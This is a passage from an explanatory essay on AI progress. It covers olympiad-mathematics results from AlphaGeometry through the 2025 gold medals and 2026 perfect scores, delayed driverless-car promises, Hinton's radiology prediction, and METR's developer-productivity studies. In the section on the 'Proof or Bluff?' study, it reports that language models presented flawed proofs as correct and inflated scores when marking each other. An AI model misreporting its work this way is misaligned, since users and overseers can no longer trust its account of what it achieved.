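Scores kept rising after GPT-5. At its release, GPT-5 scored about 25% on the full version of Humanity's Last Exam without tools such as web search. Thirteen months later the best text-only score was 61.4%, which implies at least 53% on the full version by the calculation above. This is only one benchmark, and differences in how the models were tested may explain part of the gap, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the view that progress had stopped in August 2025.

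## Gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students, requires proofs that people mark, whereas most benchmarks for language models require short answers that a program can check. More than 100 countries send teams of up to six. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. The problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging things. The organisers reject problems that are too similar to known ones, so a model can't do well just by reproducing solutions from its training data.

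Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42. Evan Chen, who helped mark the 2024 and 2025 contests, describes the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). Before the exam, the organisers decide how many points each kind of partial progress will earn. Markers called coordinators then agree each score with the student's team leaders. About half of the contestants win medals, and roughly 8% win gold. The cutoff for gold changes every year, and was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

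Chen also rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on his MOHS scale. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes a rating of 30 as medium-hard, 40 as hard and 50 as "brutal". The ratings are one person's judgement, but Chen coaches the American team and other olympiad specialists respect his opinion. A typical contest has two easy, two medium and two hard problems.

AI systems went from solving only geometry problems to gold-medal scores in eighteen months.

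| Date | System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AlphaGeometry | 30 geometry problems from past olympiads | 25 solved |
| July 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 IMO | 28 of 42 points (silver) |
| Spring 2025 | Eleven language models | 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad | 0.9 to 12.6 of 42 points |
| July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model | 2025 IMO | About 13 of 42 points (no medal) |
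| July 2025 | Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2025 IMO | 35 of 42 points each (gold) |
| July 2026 | Several systems | 2026 IMO | Reportedly 42 of 42 points |

### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry combined a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that makes logical deductions. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two take turns. The engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies the rules of geometry until it reaches the conclusion or can deduce nothing new. If it gets stuck, the language model suggests an extra point for the diagram and the engine tries again.

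Suppose a triangle has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. One way is to add a point D halfway between B and C. The line AD then divides the triangle into two smaller ones with matching sides, so their angles match too. The engine can make these deductions, but it can't add D, because the problem doesn't mention it. Olympiad geometry is hard to automate in large part because there are infinitely many points that could be added.

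Few geometry proofs existed in a form that a computer could read, so the researchers generated their own. They had the engine deduce everything it could from nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, then traced each conclusion back to the facts behind it. When a proof used a point that the statement of the theorem did not need, the language model could learn from it as an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which had added points.

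AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from olympiads since 2000. Trinh and colleagues report that the best earlier program, which used an algebraic technique called Wu's method, solved 10, and that GPT-4 solved none. The test left out about a quarter of the relevant geometry problems because AlphaGeometry's specialised language could not express them.

The increase from 10 to 25 problems makes the language model look more important than it was. The new engine solved 14 by itself, and 18 with hand-written rules for adding points. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) then found in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* that a purely symbolic approach using Wu's method solved 21. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solved 25, and that better rules for choosing them solved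 28. As with AlphaGo, part of the jump probably came from a well-funded team taking up a problem few others had worked on.

By February 2025, AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first version. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) attributes the improvement to a more expressive language, a faster search and a better language model, among other changes. Later that year, a language-model agent called InternGeometry solved 44 of 50 past problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that InternGeometry needed 13,000 training examples, 0.004% as many as AlphaGeometry 2. That count excludes the text already used to train its underlying language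 model.

### AlphaProof and the 2024 silver medal

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof for the other subjects, using an approach based on AlphaZero, its program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaProof chooses proof steps instead of game moves, and writes them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. For example, to prove that there is a prime number larger than n, a good first step is to let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The next step is to prove that p is larger than n. If it were not, p would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore the difference between them, which is impossible because the difference is 1 and no prime divides 1.

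*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes the system. A neural network with 3 billion weights suggests steps and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a tree search explores the most promising ones. Each step has a reward of −1, which encourages short proofs. If a step splits the goal into several parts, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest, because every part must be proved.

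AlphaProof needed many different problems to practise on, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. The researchers used a Gemini language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, producing about 80 million versions in total. Some translations were wrong, but they were still useful practice because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them. Training on these problems took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof also learned from people. Before it started practising, it had trained on a large amount of code and mathematical text and imitated about 300,000 steps from human proofs.

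For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained further on the problem itself and on hundreds of thousands of variations generated by a language model, including simpler cases and generalisations. On 258 past IMO problems outside geometry, it solved 33% with two minutes on one chip, 44% with twelve hours, and 58% with the extra training, which took an average of 500 chip-days per problem. It solved more than 70% of the algebra and number theory problems but only 20% of the combinatorics problems.

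At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof ruled out many of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five, including Problem 6, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged AlphaProof's proofs by the official rules and gave them full marks. The combined score was 28, one point short of gold.

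The silver medal isn't directly comparable with a student's, because a student would also score higher with two or three days for each problem. But Lean checked AlphaProof's proofs, so there was little doubt that they were correct.

### From bluffing to gold in 2025

In early 2025, language models could often find the right answer to a competition problem but could rarely prove it. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO and is similarly difficult. They ran the first tests within hours of the problems' release and added newer models later. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts marked each attempt.

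Seven of the eleven models scored under 5%. The best score, 12.6 out of 42 (30%), came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the problems were public. OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1.2 points, although o1 had done well on the AIME, which requires only a whole number from 0 to 999 for each answer. Training that rewards correct final answers does not necessarily teach a model to justify them. Many models generalized from a pattern in small cases without proving that it always held.

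Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. They also marked one another's work poorly, even with a correct solution and a marking scheme to consult. When Petrov and colleagues used models as markers, the models inflated some scores by a factor of up to 22. Such unreliable marking made it harder to use reinforcement learning to teach models to write proofs in ordinary language, because training needs a reliable way to reward good proofs.

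Four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six IMO problems. They worked from the original problems, wrote their proofs in English and kept to the contest's time limits. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company had developed new ways to train models on tasks that are hard to check (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). He said that the methods were general and that the company had not built the model specifically for the IMO. Google DeepMind's model explored several possible solutions at once before giving an answer. The company also trained it on theorem-proving data, let it use a collection of good solutions to other problems and gave it general tips on IMO problems (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

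OpenAI asked three former IMO medallists to mark each of its model's proofs independently and then agree on a score. Google DeepMind submitted its model's proofs to the official coordinators, who used the same criteria as for students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's score and said that the coordinators had found the proofs clear and mostly easy to follow. The coordinators checked the proofs but did not verify how Google DeepMind had run the model.

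OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* places the announcement right after the closing ceremony. The organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025). Google DeepMind published its result on 21 July with Dolinar's statement. Thang Luong, who led its olympiad team, objected that OpenAI's markers had not followed the official guidelines (TechRepublic, *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*).

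Luong worked for a competitor, but he had a point. Before the contest, Myers had explained in an online discussion that a fair comparison with students requires the official marking schemes, which are not public (Myers and Buzzard, 2025). Scientific American reports that 35 was the minimum for gold, so if an official coordinator had taken one point off any of OpenAI's proofs, the model would have won silver. However, OpenAI published its proofs, and Epoch AI found no logical gap in them. That makes a large error unlikely, even if nobody can confirm the exact score.

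A bigger uncertainty is how much help the models had. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a marker warns that a few extra words in the instructions can make a problem much easier, for example by mentioning a number that appears in the answer. Google DeepMind described the tips it gave its model as general, but outsiders could not check either company's process from the proofs alone.

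Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher than the two models, including five who scored 42.

### Did the gold medals show new abilities?

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that the gold medals revealed little about new AI capabilities. Before the contest, its *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had already distinguished results that would generate excitement from those that would be informative. It noted that AlphaProof had solved four of six problems in 2024.

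The argument starts with the problems, which were unusually uneven in difficulty.

| 2025 problem | Chen's rating | Subject | What it required, according to Epoch AI | The two companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | One insight | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | Long, routine work | Solved |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | Trying the obvious approach | Solved |
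| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Checking many cases | Solved |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | Trying the obvious approach | Solved |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof | Not solved |

Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that period were rated 50. The models solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which put their ability somewhere in the wide range between medium and brutal. The results did not show whether the models could solve hard problems, and they ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

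AI systems had already solved problems at least as difficult. In May 2025, Google announced that an earlier version of Deep Think had solved a USA olympiad problem rated 30. In 2024, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so its results could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof on difficult problems.

Epoch AI then looked at the proofs and found no sign of a new kind of reasoning. Problem 1 asks about sets of lines that cover a triangular grid of points. A person can see that, in any grid with more than three points along each side, one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so only the smallest grid needs detailed checking. Chen explains this step in a sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra, perhaps because they could not picture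 the triangle. On Problem 3, the hardest one they solved, they made the straightforward substitutions a human contestant would make.

Epoch AI did consider the models' reliability an achievement. Each model had one chance to submit an answer to each problem and produced five complete proofs. Computers can't check proofs written in ordinary language, so this success might carry over to other work that experts can judge but a program can't.

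Publicly available models scored lower on the 2025 IMO than the claim that they were already close might suggest. MathArena tests models on new contests before they could have trained on the problems. Among models released before the IMO, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with only 31.6%, even though it wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose one for marking. MathArena titled its report "Not Even Bronze". None of the public models solved Problem 1. Epoch AI's more favourable description used Gemini's best result from four such attempts, which included a full solution to Problem 3 and substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5.

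The mathematician Siddhartha Gadgil thought that even a score of 31% made the model "clearly smarter than me (and perhaps most working mathematicians)" (Gadgil (2025), in *AI for Mathematics*). The experimental models scored almost three times as many points.

Better use of an existing model could close that gap, according to Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through four stages, with no further training:

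1. It wrote a solution, then reviewed and improved it. The review mattered partly because Gemini usually used up its limit of 32,768 tokens of reasoning on the first attempt.
2. In a separate role as a checker, it listed any errors and unjustified steps.
3. It corrected the solution and submitted it to the checker again.
4. The program accepted a solution only after it had passed five checks in a row, and otherwise kept revising or gave up.

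Huang and Yang report correct proofs of Problems 1 to 5. In their first version, they gave Gemini hints to use mathematical induction for Problem 1 and coordinates for Problem 2. They later obtained both proofs without hints, using more computing power. The same program also solved the first five problems with Grok-4 and GPT-5, though GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its training data might have included the solutions.

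Epoch AI noted that nobody had independently verified the original claim. Huang and Yang also ran the program as many times as they needed, while the companies had to submit one answer. The best support for their method comes from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, held after they released the program. MathArena ran the program with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the contest problems, and it scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%.

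This evidence supports Epoch AI's main claim. A model that failed to win bronze in ordinary use could probably write gold-level proofs if it spent more computing time checking its own work. Still, the models made progress even if they gained little new ability. In the spring, a mathematician using them would have had to check every proof and would have found most of them worthless. By July, two companies had models that could produce five sound proofs on the first try. An OpenAI researcher also claimed that its model recognized it did not have the answer to Problem 6. That would be an improvement on the models Petrov and colleagues tested, which presented flawed proofs as correct.

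### Perfect scores and FrontierMath in 2026

Problem 6 gave sceptics reason to think that a difficult kind of reasoning was still out of reach. Huang and Yang concluded from their failures that complex combinatorics remained a significant obstacle. Epoch AI mentioned an older problem, rated only 35, that seemed to require creativity. AlphaProof and every public model had failed on it, and a public version of Deep Think got it wrong all six times Epoch AI tested it.

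AI systems apparently overcame this obstacle in less than a year. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, reports that several systems scored 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai. The author, who in January had given an 80% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, does not name the systems or the people who marked their proofs, and relied heavily on two AI models to check the predictions. This is weaker evidence than Dolinar's confirmation of Google DeepMind's score in 2025. Even if the scores are right, the hardest problem of 2026 may have been easier than Problem 6 of 2025. But most contests include two hard problems, so a perfect score would normally show the ability that the 2025 contest did not test.

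Scores on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark rose even more. Its hardest section, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the month of the gold medals, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

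The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but those errors explain only a little of the increase. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would mean the best model had solved less than 9% of the rest.

Another reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and received access to almost all of the original questions. Epoch AI disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced o3's score. Independent confirmation on new problems would make Astra's result more convincing. FrontierMath also scores only final answers, not proofs, so it can't show whether a model's reasoning is sound. The IMO tests proofs but uses only school-level mathematics. High scores on both are better evidence of broad mathematical ability than a high score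 on only one.

These later results don't refute Epoch AI's argument, which was about what people could learn from six problems in July 2025. But they count against the idea that the failure on Problem 6 was a sign that progress was about to stop. They also fit the view that the gold medals were one step in a rapid improvement, though the medals alone gave little evidence of how fast later progress would be.

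In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei measured the longer trend by how long the best human solvers need per problem. He estimated about 0.1 minutes for the school-mathematics test GSM8K, 1 minute for the MATH benchmark, 10 for the AIME and 100 for the IMO. Two more tenfold increases would reach 10,000 minutes, or about a month of full-time work. But Wei chose the four tests himself, and all of them contain problems that someone has already solved.

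Research differs from olympiad problems in more than length. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted in Willison (2025), noted that IMO contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the likely obstacles for AI, but added that it might overcome some of them soon. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus argued that olympiad skills are far from the most important ones in research, and called a prediction of world-class AI mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy".

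Litt's cautious view has held up better than Marcus's confident one. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, by August 2026 AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and formal proof checkers had confirmed them. This does not make the agents world-class mathematicians, because solving questions posed by others is only part of a mathematician's work. Several people who responded to the blog's author doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write a publishable paper by themselves.

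## Driverless cars and radiology, where predictions ran ahead of events

People chose the five milestones in hindsight, and a list made this way looks fast even if progress as a whole is slow.

Suppose that in 2010 researchers name twenty things AI can't yet do and predict that it will do all of them by 2020. AI first does five of them in 2014, seven in 2020 and eight in 2026. The average wait is 10.9 years, so progress is a little slower than predicted. But anyone who lists only the most surprising results will pick the five from 2014 and conclude that AI is six years ahead of expectations.

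Even a complete list of achievements can mislead if someone draws it up too soon. In 2015 only those five things have happened, so the list includes only achievements that came early. Only someone who kept the original twenty predictions can see the late ones.

Driverless cars and the reading of medical scans belong on the full list for the 2010s. Both rely on image recognition, which was improving rapidly, and well-informed people predicted quick success in both. These examples don't show the average pace of progress, because people choose failures with hindsight, just as they choose successes. They are more useful for explaining why a system that scores well on tests may take years to become a working product.

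### What companies promised about driverless cars

| Date | Who | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's driverless car project | His team would try to make sure his 11-year-old son never needed a driving licence, which he could get in four and a half years | By late 2019 the project offered a few driverless rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona |
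| December 2015 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Tesla's first taxi rides without anyone in the driver's seat came in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |
| August 2016 | Ford | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" car in commercial service in 2021 | Ford closed down Argo AI, its driverless car partner, in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, president of Lyft | Driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its driverless car division in 2021 |
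| March 2018 | Waymo, Google's former project | Up to 20,000 new cars in the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day | Waymo reached about 7% of that number of trips in 2026 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service in 2020 |

These people had products to sell and investors to impress, so their promises are weak evidence of what independent experts believed. But the companies also spent billions of dollars trying to keep those promises. Uber sold its driverless car division in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, after one dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

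Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which counts 15 markets. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, had counted 14 cities in September, when Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

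Growth has been uneven. Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But total rides that quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter, and the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

Tesla is much further behind its own promise. It had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in November 2026, up from 42 in May, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this included miles with a human supervisor.

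The predictions were wrong about timing and scale, but driverless taxis did arrive. Waymo's service became a normal way to get around several cities roughly five to ten years later than promised.

### How safe the cars are

Waymo reported 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard calculates a rate of 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data. The count includes any contact, however minor, so it can't be compared directly with police figures for human drivers, who leave many small bumps unreported.

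Waymo's researchers published a better comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Over 56.7 million miles without a driver, their cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Waymo analysed its own record, but it had to report crashes to the government, which makes the data easier to check.

Deaths are too rare to compare as confidently. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, explained why in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random at that rate, a fleet has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without one. A company would therefore need about that many miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were no more deadly than human drivers. Kothari puts Waymo's total at more than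 200 million miles in August 2026.

### Why better vision was not enough

In 2015, the year of Urmson's and Musk's promises, ResNet cut the error rate on ImageNet to 3.57%, which is still about one mistake in every 28 photographs. A car sees each object many times, and most driverless cars also use radar and laser sensors, so the figure doesn't convert into a rate of driving mistakes. But human drivers typically go hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes serious enough for the police to record. A program can do very well on ImageNet without being nearly that reliable.

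Most driving is routine, and the remaining difficulties are rare and varied. Suppose there are 100 kinds of unusual situation, such as a flooded road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each occurs once per million miles on average. After a million miles of testing, a fleet will have missed about 37 of them, because the chance of missing any given kind is e^(−1), or 37%. It will then encounter one of those 37 about once every 27,000 miles. After three million miles, it will have missed about five kinds and will encounter one of them about once every 200,000 miles.

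Some situations on real roads occur once in a hundred million miles, so a fleet has to drive very far to encounter them. A car may handle an unfamiliar situation correctly, but its developers can't count on it. Simulation helps less than it does in Go because the rules of Go generate every possible position, while developers have to think of a road hazard before they can simulate it. Gaining experience on real roads was also slow at first. Kothari reports that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million.

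Driverless cars still had trouble with rare situations in 2026. Texas Public Radio reports that Waymo recalled vehicles in May after floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways because cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued two recalls.

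Waymo's cars also still get human help. By Hubbard's count, remote staff assisted stopped cars in California 161,824 times in three months, or about four times for every 100 rides. A human driver can correct a program's mistakes, so driver assistance is useful long before a car can drive alone. Without a driver, the program must be far more reliable, even if the task is otherwise the same.

### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

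Radiologists are doctors who use X-rays and other scans to diagnose and treat disease. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers who built AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." *Should I have become a radiologist?* (Kawthalkar) quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that he allowed ten years at most, a limit that ran out in late 2026.

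The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. He points out that Hinton's prediction about image diagnosis was within his expertise, but his advice about training doctors depended on much that was outside it.

Test results soon seemed to support the prediction. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University trained CheXNet, a convolutional network, on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and compared it with four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 420 others. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a reader's pneumonia diagnoses that are right (precision) with the share of real cases the reader finds (recall):

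F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both scores are low partly because the reference answers came from radiologists, who often disagreed with one another. The radiologists also worked without the patients' medical histories, which they would normally consult.

Eadicicco (2026), in *This job has become the ultimate case study*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised 1,357 AI medical devices, 1,041 of them for radiology.

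According to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, the number of active radiologists in the United States instead grew by about 10% in ten years, and hospitals still have a severe shortage. At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, the radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to more than 400 (Lohr, 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*). Radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

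Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that radiologists' average pay was $520,000 in 2025, more than 48% higher than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that period, so the real increase was closer to 10%. A later survey by the medical website Medscape put average pay at $571,000.

In 2025 Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects a radiologist and AI to interpret most scans together within a few years. This claim is much weaker than his original one, because a hospital that needs both still has to train radiologists.

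### Reading one kind of image and doing the job

Most radiology programs look for one finding in one type of scan, such as lung nodules on a chest CT. Mousa explains that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the programs but only a minority of scans.

A program's accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points in a new hospital, partly because hospitals use different equipment and record their data differently. Developers often train and test on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, so benchmarks overrepresent easy cases. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the scan.

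Even an accurate program can create work. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a disease, and a program detects 90% of them and correctly clears 90% of the others. It raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, and someone has to check all 108. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection programs can slow radiologists down by making them work out which detections are real.

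Radiology had seen a gap between tests and practice before. In trials in the 1990s, an early kind of AI seemed to help radiologists find breast cancer. The FDA approved it in 1998, and by 2010 doctors were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics that adopted it performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Mousa cites a 2004 trial that suggests one reason. Doctors who used the software found barely half of the cancers, while doctors without it found 68%. The difference was largest when the software missed the cancer, and many doctors seemed to treat the lack of a warning as reassurance.

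A program that read every scan perfectly would do only part of a radiologist's job. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all the interpretation, the same radiologists could handle at most 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.6 times, as many cases. Interpretation probably takes up a larger share of the work of the many radiologists who now read scans from home, so they may be easier to replace.

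Greater demand for scans can absorb a gain in radiologists' speed. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists worked faster, but doctors also ordered more scans. Scans per insured American rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008, though only partly because of the change to digital images. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

Payment and insurance rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, since one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. In 2026 Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could already replace many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this,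 but the rules prevent hospitals from testing his claim in practice.

That weakens Gans's conclusion that radiologists are an early indicator for other workers, who should be reassured that radiologists still have jobs. Writers and programmers do not need a licence, and no insurance policy requires a human to sign their work.

The technology is also becoming less narrow. In November 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* described models that examine a whole scan for many conditions and draft a report. In an internal study of more than 237,000 scans, the models identified about 40% more confirmed findings on average, and the company says that errors were no more common in the drafts than in the radiologists' original reports. The 40% figure counts the findings the models added but does not subtract those they missed.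 The company sells the software, and nobody outside it has confirmed the results. If the results are correct, they remove one of the main reasons Hinton was wrong about image analysis, but not the reasons he was wrong about jobs.

### Do language models show the same gap?

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, tested whether AI helped experienced programmers. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large software projects for an average of five years. They supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

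The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The study was small, and these developers knew their code so well that they had less to gain than a newcomer. Many were also new to Cursor. Still, the study showed that even experts can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a reason to distrust surveys about productivity.

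METR later examined why good benchmark scores had not led to faster work. It gave 18 tasks from the same kind of projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests about 38% of the time, but METR found none of the solutions it reviewed ready to use as is. They often lacked documentation or adequate tests, or didn't meet the project's standards. Coding benchmarks usually check only whether the code passes the tests.

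In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and more developers. Those who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR warned that these estimates probably understated the time saved, because many developers had left out tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Their reluctance suggests that AI probably helps them, though the first trial shows that developers can be wrong about this.

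In a larger study of output in 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so users may not have wanted much of the extra software.

Todd's point that jobs mix different kinds of work could explain the gap between 180% and 30%. If writing code made up 36% of the work behind a release, making that part 2.8 times faster would raise total output by a factor of

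1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.3

The real share may differ, since 180% is the highest estimate and people might write more code without writing it more efficiently.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, turned observations like these into a general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades to do so. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. A new method can appear in months. Products take longer because developers have to make them reliable, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and adoption takes longer still because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity until they changed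 their layout to suit it, which took about forty years.

One could accept all this and still argue that slow adoption tells us little about what AI can do. Every important technology spread slowly, even those that worked well from the start, so we would see slow adoption whether AI was weak or strong. Someone who judged electric motors by factory output in 1900 would have badly underestimated them.

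In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that blaming slow adoption is an excuse for abilities the models lack. Companies hire people all the time, and a skilled immigrant can become useful in a new country almost immediately. If models could do what skilled workers do, he argues, companies would adopt them even more readily than they hire people, because they could copy a model that had worked well.

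Patel illustrates the missing ability with a biologist who has to decide whether dots on a slide are macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a network could easily learn this. Patel replies that it would rarely be worth training one network for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. People are valuable, he argues, because they learn such things on the job. Radiology programs that each look for one finding also lack this ability. Patel still expects AI that learns as people do within ten to twenty years.

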